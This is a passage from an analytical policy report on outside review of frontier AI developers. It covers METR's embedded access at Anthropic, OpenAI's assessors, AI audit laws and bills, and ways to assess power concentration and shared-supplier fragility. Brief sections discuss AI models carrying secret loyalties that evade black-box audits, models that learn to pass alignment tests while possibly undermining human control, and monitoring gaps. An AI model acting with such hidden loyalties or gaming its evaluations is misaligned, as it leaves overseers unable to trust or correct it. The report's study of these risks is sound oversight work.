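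A company that agrees to review voluntarily can also refuse it. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Amodei promised evaluators deeper access the same month. A company may have good reasons to prefer one reviewer to another, but under voluntary terms it does not have to convince anyone of them.

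Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work better than the legal position, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic also appears to see a role for the state, since it plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators. On that reading, the voluntary terms are a first stage, and their value depends partly on what replaces them.

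### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

The two largest arrangements so far differ in how much freedom they give outside reviewers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and offices. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

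OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced separate agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal workings).

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safety practices and commitments, incidents, and the alignment of models and their training | Varies by agreement; scheming in Apollo's case |
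| Duration | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo's pilot |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Limited to the agreed scope |
| Who chose the questions | Anthropic named the broad subjects, and METR writes its own assessments | OpenAI and each assessor agreed on a scope |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in set categories | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

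METR began its work at Anthropic before the October announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a study that ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The study shows that a review on the company's terms can produce an outside judgement on an important question within a few months, even though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

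Anthropic's other evaluators, which include Accenture and the biological-risk specialist SecureBio, have less access and weaker rights to publish. Anthropic has acknowledged that it approves reports from newer evaluators, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). So a reader needs to know which evaluator wrote a report before deciding how much to infer from what it omits.

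The publication terms arose from a dispute. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had nonetheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic announced its terms with METR two days later.

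Under those terms, Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of the categories it may redact. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of the company's models as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed, but it cannot reverse a redaction it considers unjustified.

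OpenAI's programme has drawn a different complaint, that agreements with a fixed scope fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September 2026. NPR, the American public broadcaster, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz covered this criticism in November. The difference matters most when an evaluator finds something unexpected. Suppose an Apollo researcher studying scheming notices that OpenAI's engineers can change a customer's system without telling the customer. An employee could ask another team about it, but an assessor with a fixed scope might first have to ask OpenAI to widen the agreement.

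OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, which suggests that more may follow, and it defends redactions as protecting confidential information. A fixed scope also has a security rationale, since Hurel and colleagues recommend limiting access to what a particular evaluation requires. That rationale justifies a narrow start, but it does not show that a narrow agreement keeps a promise of employee-level access. The critics are right about that gap unless later phases close it.

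Neither company appears to have set up its arrangement to examine power asymmetry or systemic fragility. Amodei's pledge covers safety practices, incidents and alignment, and Accenture's work covers models, their alignment and their safeguards. At OpenAI, Apollo is studying scheming. METR's study of the pace of research comes closest, because a developer whose models improve much faster than everyone else's may gain power over others. However, METR measured the pace and did not assess who would gain from it.

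Employee-like access might still let an evaluator investigate such questions if the company agreed. In the invented case, an evaluator at the developer could ask to read the ministry's contract and the log of changes to its system. Publishing the answer could be harder, because the names of the ten banks, the terms of the ministry's contract and the number of claimants the ministry screens might all count as customer data. A redaction category meant to protect customers could then also hide how far they depend on the developer.

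## The case for public authority and the case for public evidence

Two groups of critics think METR's right to object publicly to such a redaction is not enough. One wants a public body whose review a company cannot refuse. The other wants companies and evaluators to publish much more of their evidence before anyone gives a verdict.

### Access that a company can withdraw

SE Gyges rejects Anthropic's comparison of METR with bank examiners because METR's staff know that Anthropic can remove them if they cause trouble, whereas no company can opt out of legally required oversight.

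The threat of losing access could affect a review even if nobody states it. Suppose an evaluator at the developer in the invented case finds that engineers changed the ministry's system without approval. If the evaluator reports this bluntly, it might lose next year's access, which it needs to study other dangers, so it has a reason to soften the wording. Readers could not tell whether it had done so.

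Gyges also doubts METR's independence and its capacity. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks the standards for accountants would rule out auditors with such ties. METR also accepts free use of models from AI companies, which could be worth millions of dollars. Gyges traces a further $10 million through a programme at the RAND Corporation to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR, but admits having no proof. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

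These objections differ in strength. The ties are a reason for caution, but they did not stop METR from finding that Anthropic's report failed to support its conclusion about automated research. More money could solve the staffing problem, but neither more staff nor more independent funding would give METR the right to stay if Anthropic expelled it. METR could at least make the expulsion public, and customers and legislators could draw their own conclusions. METR can therefore warn others, but somebody else would have to act on the warning. In an older statement, reproduced in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said that it had not meant to claim "to be providing meaningful oversight or accountability".

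Many advocacy groups want the law to govern external review. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to US Senate leaders in September with a coalition that included Common Cause and Consumer Reports. The groups welcomed the companies' voluntary commitments but asked Congress to make independent audits mandatory and to have the government, not the companies, set the safety standards.

### What bank examiners can do

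A federal examiner may inspect all the affairs of a US national bank and question its officers under oath. The bank cannot choose the examiner, limit the subjects or end the examination. If examiners find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it and remove its managers. Gyges says that bank regulators send people to prison, though that takes a prosecutor and a court.

An invited evaluator has none of these powers. METR can interview Anthropic's staff and recommend fixes, but it cannot require the staff to answer or the company to make the fixes.

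Under the US Bank Service Company Act, regulators may also examine work that a bank contracts out, much as if the bank did the work itself. In the invented case, an examiner could follow the payments system from the ten banks to the developer. But the Act would not obviously let the examiner see the ministry's contract or the stronger version that the developer keeps for its own research.

US bank examination reports are confidential, and a bank may not even publish its own rating without permission. METR, unlike bank examiners, is free to tell the public what it thinks. Examiners may also fail to use their powers. They had found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, but the Federal Reserve later concluded that its supervisors had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

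### What the law requires

Few laws give anyone comparable powers over AI developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on rules that require developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Fewer rules require them to let outsiders check the work, as the table shows.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who must review | Required independence | What may stay unpublished |
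|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | Voluntary; one way to comply with the AI Act | Outside evaluators, for each systemic risk, with two exceptions | Independent of the developer, with relevant expertise | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Nobody, but developers must disclose what part outside evaluators played | None | Trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each removal as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years |
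| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Nobody | None | Material that the developer removes on similar grounds |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; audits begin in January 2028 | An outside auditor, every year | Relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest of the kinds the law specifies | Parts of the audit report, though the state receives the report itself |
| White House accord | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 | An external auditor that each company hires | "Independent" | Potentially everything, since none of the agreed deadlines is for publication |

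The European rules combine a broad duty with strong public powers. Under Appendix 3.5, a developer may do without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must count the missing evidence as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators must have adequate information security and agree to protect commercial secrets.

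The AI Act itself is compulsory. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, test models or appoint independent experts to test them, and order companies to withdraw models from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If the developer in the invented case listed concentration of power among its systemic risks, an outsider would examine that risk under Appendix 3.5 by testing the model. The test could show that the model obeys an order to pick out claimants who have criticised the minister, but not whether any official would be in a position to refuse that order, which depends on how the ministry works.

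The AI Act also places duties on users of AI. A public body that uses a high-risk system, or a bank that uses one to judge creditworthiness, must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, describe its human oversight and complaints arrangements, and send the results to a regulator. These duties cover part of the ministry's power over claimants, but they do not address what happens if ten banks fail together. They also do not require an outside reviewer, and an amendment has postponed them until December 2027.

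European financial law deals with that better. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, supervisors can designate a technology supplier as critical to the financial system, inspect its premises and penalise it for refusing to cooperate. When deciding whether to designate a supplier, they consider how many important institutions depend on it and how easily those institutions could replace it. This is close to an assessment of systemic fragility, but it covers only the financial system and would leave out the ministry.

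### American states and the White House

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state law to require an annual independent audit of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The law firm Cooley (2026) says auditors must decide whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, assess its internal controls and identify any material deviations. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report, and to send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

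Illinois legislators changed the bill in response to concerns from Anthropic, Republican senators and others. According to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, the amendments clarified who may audit and how to protect proprietary information, and delayed the law by a year. When asked about the bill's reliance on a profession that barely exists, the legislator Daniel Didech said that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the audits.

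Illinois's audits confirm that companies comply with "their own standards", as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) puts it. The auditor will not decide whether a model is safe enough to use. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can seek penalties. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is about 0.6% of a year's revenue.

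Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the Illinois, California and New York laws are now similar enough to act as a national standard. If so, the standard covers very few risks related to power or fragility. All three laws address catastrophic risk, which in Illinois means mass casualties or property damage that a model contributes to by helping with weapons, attacking autonomously or escaping its developer's control. A faulty update that stopped payments at ten banks would not count, however much it cost, because the model would not have attacked anyone or escaped. A ministry's use of an obedient model to watch its critics would not count either.

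The state laws also require the harm to come from a single incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft from June 2026 left this condition out. A law without the condition could cover harm that builds up slowly, but to cover a loss of power, it would still have to define that loss as harm.

The White House accord has a similar focus. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, promised controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and prevent unauthorised hacking. An external auditor is to assess whether those controls work, and a committee of each company's board is to read the auditor's reports. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. Rugaber, Weissert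 and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote the signatories as saying that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadlines also mean that an auditor could start work a month before the company has written the standards to check. The accord does not cover power asymmetry or systemic fragility.

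### The bills before Congress

Three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law, would give the federal government much stronger powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, comes closest to what Gyges wants. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. The government would set safety standards. It could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release but have independent organisations do the testing. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would use similar organisations and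 set no binding federal safety standards.

Of the SAFE provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe, the limits on capability growth bear most directly on power, because a developer that automates its own research might pull far ahead of everyone else. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This liability might give a developer a financial reason to prevent an outage at ten banks, but it would do less about ten banks that all refuse the same borrower, since each bank might have intended its refusal. Most of SAFE's measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

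Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. A company can support public authority in general and still prefer a version that leaves most decisions to the company.

Congress also has to choose between public and private testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on one proposal, observes that a federal duty to test models would be only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that would administer it. It also suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing, since there are only about five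 frontier developers. This argument is weaker for systemic-impact assessments, which also involve thousands of banks, ministries and other users, because one federal team could not visit them all.

### When the government gains the power

The main objection to public authority is that the government may be the actor gaining power. In the invented case, the ministry belongs to the government that would appoint the reviewer. An official who reports that the ministry can now watch too many claimants may be criticising a policy chosen by their own superiors. The government could also threaten to block a developer's model in order to obtain favours, such as a version of the system with fewer checks on whom the government investigates.

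Governments can be secretive too. In early November 2026 the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing AI models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect put current practice into law, because companies already need something close to approval before a release. If so, the public cannot read the rules officials use to decide whether to approve a release. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force that oversees the White House accord, and intelligence agencies have their own reasons to want both powerful models and secrecy.

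Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a simple automated calculation, not advanced AI, shows how badly a state can check itself. Between 2015 and 2019 the government estimated welfare recipients' earnings by averaging their annual income and demanded repayment of debts that many did not owe. It unlawfully collected about A$750 million from some 380,000 people. A tribunal member ruled in 2017 that the averaging could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept using the method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients had little chance of learning about the ruling. The government abandoned the method only when a case reached the Federal Court in 2019.

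Supporters of public authority reply that different branches of the state can check one another. Courts can overrule a ministry, as the Federal Court case eventually showed, but only if someone knows enough to sue. Legislatures can demand documents without waiting for a lawsuit. The British parliamentary committee did something similar when it asked Anthropic for METR's redacted findings, though it was asking a company rather than a ministry. A legislature may be less interested in demanding documents when its majority supports the government.

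Several regulators are harder to control than one. If federal law allows it, the Illinois attorney general can act when a federal agency will not. The Foundation for American Innovation reported that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on outside auditing. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. A company would then face more than one set of rules, but some duplication would be reasonable in exchange for a second regulator that the first cannot stop.

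Private auditors under public supervision, which Brundage and colleagues prefer, would partly separate the examination from the government's interests, because the auditors' staff would not answer to the minister. But the minister's colleagues might control the auditors' accreditation, so the supervising body would need its own legal protection from political pressure.

These replies work best if the choice of reviewer depends on who stands to gain. A financial regulator is a sensible reviewer of the developer's hold over ten banks. For the ministry, the reviewer should answer to the legislature or the courts, as many national audit offices and ombudsmen do, and should not depend on the government for its budget or access. Military and intelligence uses raise harder problems, because officials can keep the whole deployment secret.

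### Evidence before verdicts

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has worked on METR's investigations, doubts that anyone is ready to certify frontier AI. Her *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) concerns loss of control, the danger that AI systems escape human direction. She argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or refute cleanly, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Researchers have no settled way of measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

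An auditor who certifies a claim under these conditions adds little knowledge. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to behave more like scientists, forming hypotheses, finding inventive ways to test them and publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust investigators not to lie about what they saw, but they could use the evidence to form their own judgement on difficult questions instead of relying on the investigators' judgement.

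She expects three benefits. AI companies could learn from one another's safety work in enough detail to copy it, which competitors find hard to arrange privately. Scientists outside the companies, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than the companies from fast progress, could help set standards. And the public could judge evaluators by how they reached their conclusions, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

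Cotra accepts that complete openness is impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on its methods but not the prompts or code behind its analysis. She still thinks a careful reader of that report could interpret the incident about as well as she could.

The argument applies to some systemic impacts more than others. No one has an agreed way to measure how much power a ministry gains from a new system, so the public would learn little from a verdict of "acceptable" alone. But banks and their supervisors have long practised for failures of shared systems. An expert who had observed a joint exercise might already be able to certify that ten banks can keep payments moving for 48 hours.

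A supporter of public authority could also object that companies decide what to publish unless a law compels them, and that a company may publish alarming evidence and still carry on. Cotra does not deny this. She expects that the world will probably need shared technical standards across the industry and across borders, but thinks that public evidence must come first so that people know what the standards should contain. The two sides disagree mainly about timing. If standards must wait for mature science, models may spread through banks and ministries before anyone can set rules for them. If legislators write detailed standards now, they may lock in tests that models have learned to pass. A law that compelled companies to produce evidence but left the standards until later would largely avoid both problems.

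### Opening the evidence to researchers

Publication helps only if someone can examine what is published. Independent researchers also need to run their own tests, because a published file covers only the questions its authors asked.

Suppose the ministry publishes figures for a year in which its system screened 100,000 claims and officials refused 4,000 of them. Of the claimants refused, 600 appealed and 30 won. A reviewer who looked only at appeals might report that 5% of the refusals were wrong. A researcher with access to the files could draw a random sample of 200 from the 3,400 claimants who never appealed. If 40 of those refusals turned out to be wrong, the error rate among people who didn't appeal would be about 20%, or roughly 680 mistaken refusals that the appeals had not revealed.

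The ministry could not post such files online, since they describe people's health and finances, but it could let approved researchers work on them in a secure room and publish only totals. The EU already requires something like this of the largest online platforms, and the European Code has a more limited version for AI models. Developers that follow the Code give a number of outside evaluators free access to models that are already on the market, and promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and publish what they find. The evaluators see the model but not the ministry's files, so the Code would not have helped the researcher with the 3,400 silent claimants.

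### Hearing the people affected

Reviewers could not learn from the files or the model why 3,400 people did not appeal. Some may have accepted the decision, while others may have received a letter they could not understand or waited on a telephone line that nobody answered. The claimants could tell reviewers their reasons without understanding machine learning. Similarly, small businesses that lost their overdrafts when ten banks changed their lending system at once could give evidence on fragility.

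The law does little to include affected groups. A non-binding recital in the EU's AI Act suggests that public bodies could involve representatives of these groups when they assess effects on fundamental rights. The outside reviews that frontier developers have accepted so far rely on technical specialists.

*Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter to the bodies that write corporate climate standards, gives a better idea of what serious participation would take. It recommends treating affected communities as a separate group from companies, experts and civil society. Companies should have no part in choosing the communities' representatives. Standards bodies should help participants who have fewer resources, and should be able to show what they did with each contribution, including their reasons for any rejection. In the invented case, a claimants' organisation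 would choose its own representatives, receive money for an adviser and get a written answer to its complaints.

Participation has limits as evidence. People who come forward may have had unusually bad experiences, and those with the least time or confidence may never be heard from. Participants' accounts are better for finding a problem than for measuring its size, so a reviewer would still want the random sample. Claimants also cannot comment usefully on a stronger in-house model if the developer has not disclosed that it exists.

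### What publication could give away

The obvious objection to publishing evidence is that it could compromise security. If an evaluator finds that a developer's monitoring misses a whole category of AI agents, an attacker could learn from a detailed report which agents to use. Security researchers have long handled this problem by telling the company first and publishing once it has had time to fix the flaw. That works for a single fault but less well for a weakness in the basic design, which a company might take years to remove.

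Trade secrets present a harder conflict. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it meant. By Cotra's reasoning, outsiders most need to see this kind of evidence. But if Anthropic is right that the material could speed up its rivals, publishing it could worsen the race that makes loss of control more likely. Cotra also hopes that companies will learn from one another's published safety work, but a detailed account of how a company trains a model to be safe may reveal how it trains a model to be capable.

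Publishing evidence of fragility can also be dangerous. A list of the banks and ministries that share one system would be useful to the public and to anyone planning an attack. The developer could avoid much of that danger by publishing that one system handles, say, 30% of the country's payments, and giving the names only to regulators. Citizens would know the size of the problem but not which banks were affected, though a customer choosing between banks might want that information.

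Most evidence about the ministry's power could be published without comparable danger. The number of people it screens, the share of refusals that officials reverse and the notice it must give before leaving the developer would be little use to a thief or a rival laboratory. Publishing these figures might embarrass the ministry or weaken the developer's position in its next negotiation, so both may prefer secrecy, but the public has little reason to accept it.

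## Can assessments of power and fragility be checked at all?

The public can learn about power from a published figure only if the figure measures something relevant to power. Some supporters of outside scrutiny doubt that reviewers have much to measure yet. Cotra thinks the science of AI risk is too immature for anyone to certify a frontier model, and Brundage and colleagues left structural risks out of their auditing design. A reviewer can establish many facts about who controls an AI system but has no accepted way to combine them into a measure of power. Fragility is easier to calculate, but no single organisation holds the necessary data.

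### How AI could concentrate power

Anyone who wants to seize or abuse power normally needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. AI systems in an army or a government might be openly loyal to the person at the top, whatever the law says. They might instead have a secret loyalty, covertly serving one person or group while appearing to work normally. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that far surpasses everyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

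*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over economies and governments without anyone plotting to take it. People exert some of that influence deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because economies and governments cannot run without them. A state that lives on taxes from people's work has a reason to listen to them, and that reason would weaken if most of its revenue came from AI profits. Competition would push firms to rely less on people, since a firm that kept them in every decision might lose to one that did not. Companies that grew rich by replacing people could then press for laws that helped them replace more. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the loss of influence could be permanent, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

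*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. A reviewer of one deployment does not have to settle that dispute, and could not, because the early signs would appear mainly in national statistics. Kulveit and colleagues note, for example, that labour's share of US output had stayed at around 60% for over a century. A lasting fall would fit their account, but it could have other causes, and nobody could trace any part of it to one ministry's benefits system.

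Stead and Hobbs offer a more useful starting point for a single deployment, because their definition of extreme concentration separates gaining power, using it to disempower people and entrenching the result. Each requires different evidence. The ministry in the invented case gains power when it can screen more claimants, which a reviewer can count. A reviewer should be able to tell from the ministry's decisions whether it uses that power to disempower people. Entrenchment mostly has to be predicted, but a reviewer can look for conditions that make it more likely, such as the loss of staff who could do the work by hand.

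### Questions about power that have answers

Both routes to concentrated power suggest facts that a reviewer could establish about the developer and the ministry.

| Question | What a reviewer could examine | Where access is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the model or its instructions? | Who has permission, whom those people report to, past changes, training data | Inside the developer and the ministry |
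| Who has the strongest version? | Which models the developer uses itself, who may use them, and how far they outperform the product on sale | Inside the developer; outsiders can compare only released models |
| Who can switch it off? | The contract, the technical controls, and a trial period without the system | Inside the ministry, and inside the developer if it has a remote switch |
| Who would notice abuse? | Planted misuse, and what happened after past alerts | Inside the ministry; published complaints give outsiders some evidence |

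In assessing who can change the model, reporting lines matter as much as the list of permissions. A rule that two people must approve every change gives little protection if both answer to the same manager. A reviewer must also consider whether someone has already given the model a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that tests through an ordinary interface detect such loyalties poorly and that inspecting the training data works better. Reviewers would therefore need access to training data, which developers have security reasons to limit, as Hurel and colleagues' ratings for such data show.

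There is also little public evidence about who can use the most capable systems. Stix and colleagues expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, and think some companies may release less to stay ahead. They recommend that developers write down who may use these systems and under what conditions. A reviewer could then compare those rules with records of who used the systems. Outsiders can see more of the hardware market. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83% of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026. That figure is evidence of power over the whole industry, but it does not show which systems a particular developer keeps for internal use.

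A trial could show that the ministry can't stop using the system without creating a large backlog, even if its contract gives it every right to leave. Suppose the ministry screens 100,000 claims a year, or about 400 each working day, and the trial shows that its remaining staff can handle only 100 a day by hand. After 20 working days without the system, 6,000 claimants would be waiting.

To find out who would notice abuse, a reviewer could have a trusted official make 40 improper searches, such as one for people who have criticised the minister, using invented claimants. If someone questions six of them, the detection rate is 15%. If each search had an independent 15% chance of detection, an abuser who made ten would have an 80% chance of being discovered (1 − 0.85¹⁰). However, the chances may not be independent. If the person who reads the alerts works for the abuser, all ten searches could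 go unnoticed.

The assessment also has to consider whether checks on the ministry have kept pace with its new powers. If the ministry used to investigate 2,000 claimants a year and now investigates 20,000, but the tribunal can still hear only 1,000 cases a year, the tribunal can hear one case for every 20 investigations, down from one for every two. A reviewer can confirm those numbers if someone recorded the figures before the system was introduced. Whether one in 20 is enough is partly a political judgement, and competent reviewers might disagree about it.

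Formal controls can also mislead reviewers by leaving out informal influence. The permission list may include the engineer who can change the system but not the minister who can call that engineer and insist on a change. Interviews would help, though people may be unwilling to tell a reviewer about such a call. These checks are better at finding missing safeguards than at proving that nobody can bypass the existing ones.

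### How far specialists agree

If reviewers cannot measure power directly, they might rely on expert opinion. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI specialists in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The specialists rated only the risks on which they had expertise. The 80 with expertise in the centralisation of power estimated, on average, an 18% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments continued as before, and an 11% chance if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in".

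The 95% confidence interval around the 18% ran from 12.1% to 24.8%, but it reflects uncertainty about the group's average, not the range of individual views. Across the survey, experts disagreed most about the likelihood of the worst outcomes. Saeri and colleagues add that estimates are especially hard to calibrate for risks that lack historical precedent, including power centralisation. They also warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do, and that people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey.

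Specialists agree more about how important power centralisation is than about how likely it is. All 272 specialists could name up to three risks that worried them most, and 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. The category also covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so some may have been thinking more of wealth than of coercion. These answers are a good reason to include power in an assessment, but they would not help a reviewer decide whether the ministry's system was acceptable.

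The survey offers even less on fragility, because none of its 24 categories covers many organisations' dependence on one supplier. The nearest category, which had 109 experts, is the risk from interactions among AI agents, including failures that spread from one system to another. Reviewers need expert opinion less for fragility, however, because much of the problem is arithmetic.

### Why one bank cannot see the problem

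If ten banks each use a separate system that fails on 1% of days, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on a given day is 10⁻²⁰. If the banks share one such system, all ten stop on 1% of days. Each bank's own assessment gives a 1% failure rate in both cases, so a reviewer confined to one bank cannot tell whether the system is shared.

Adding up the banks' failures would not reveal it either. Each bank loses three or four days a year whether the banks run independent systems or share one, so the ten together lose about 36. If the systems are independent, at least one bank is down on about 35 days a year, and customers can usually pay through another. If the banks share one system, all ten go down together on three or four days. The shared system even looks better when measured by the number of days on which any bank has trouble.

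Most real arrangements would fall somewhere in between. If a tenth of each bank's failures come from a component that all ten share, and the rest have separate causes, the chance that all ten fail on a given day is about 0.1%, or roughly one day every three years. The separate failures add almost nothing to that chance, so the reviewer needs to know what fraction of failures comes from the shared component. A bank's engineers may trace an outage to a supplier without necessarily learning that nine competitors had the same outage.

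A supervisor could learn a good deal from the dates of the failures alone. If the ten systems were independent, two or more banks would still fail on the same day once or twice a year by chance. Three or more would do so only about once in 24 years, so even one such day would be strong evidence of a common cause. The cause might be a power cut, but the supervisor would know which day to investigate.

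A record with no days when all ten banks failed together would be much less informative than a record with some. Even if the daily chance of a joint failure were 0.1%, there would be a 69% chance of a full year without one (0.999³⁶⁵). Reviewers therefore need a map of which banks depend on which suppliers as well as failure records.

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, has identified what such a map should cover. Its case study of the AI supply chain lists vulnerabilities related to criticality, concentration and substitutability (FSB, 2025). Criticality is how much stops when a supplier's service stops, for example the share of payments a bank could no longer make. Substitutability depends on whether the bank can switch to another supplier before the interruption causes serious harm. A contract with a second supplier helps little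 if switching takes six months and the bank can survive only two days without the service.

Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of suppliers' market shares, in percent. One supplier serving all ten banks gives 100², or 10,000, the maximum. Five suppliers serving two banks each give 5 × 20², or 2,000. But if four of those five rent their computers from the same cloud company and the fifth uses another, the figure for cloud services is 80² + 20², or 6,800. An assessment that counted only the AI suppliers would miss most of the concentration.

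### Different suppliers, similar mistakes

Banks that buy from different AI companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models, including 71 with answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. A bank that switches to a better model from another supplier may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

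Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, using real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed its top-ranked quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). If all 20 used the same model, 75% would get none, because every firm would reject the same people. When each firm used a language model chosen at random from a varied set, about 20% got none, which is well below 75% but far above the 0.3% expected if the firms' decisions were independent.

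Not all of that 20% is harmful. Some applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case even perfect judges would all have rejected them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on what independent models would have done, and on which models and questions the researchers compare.

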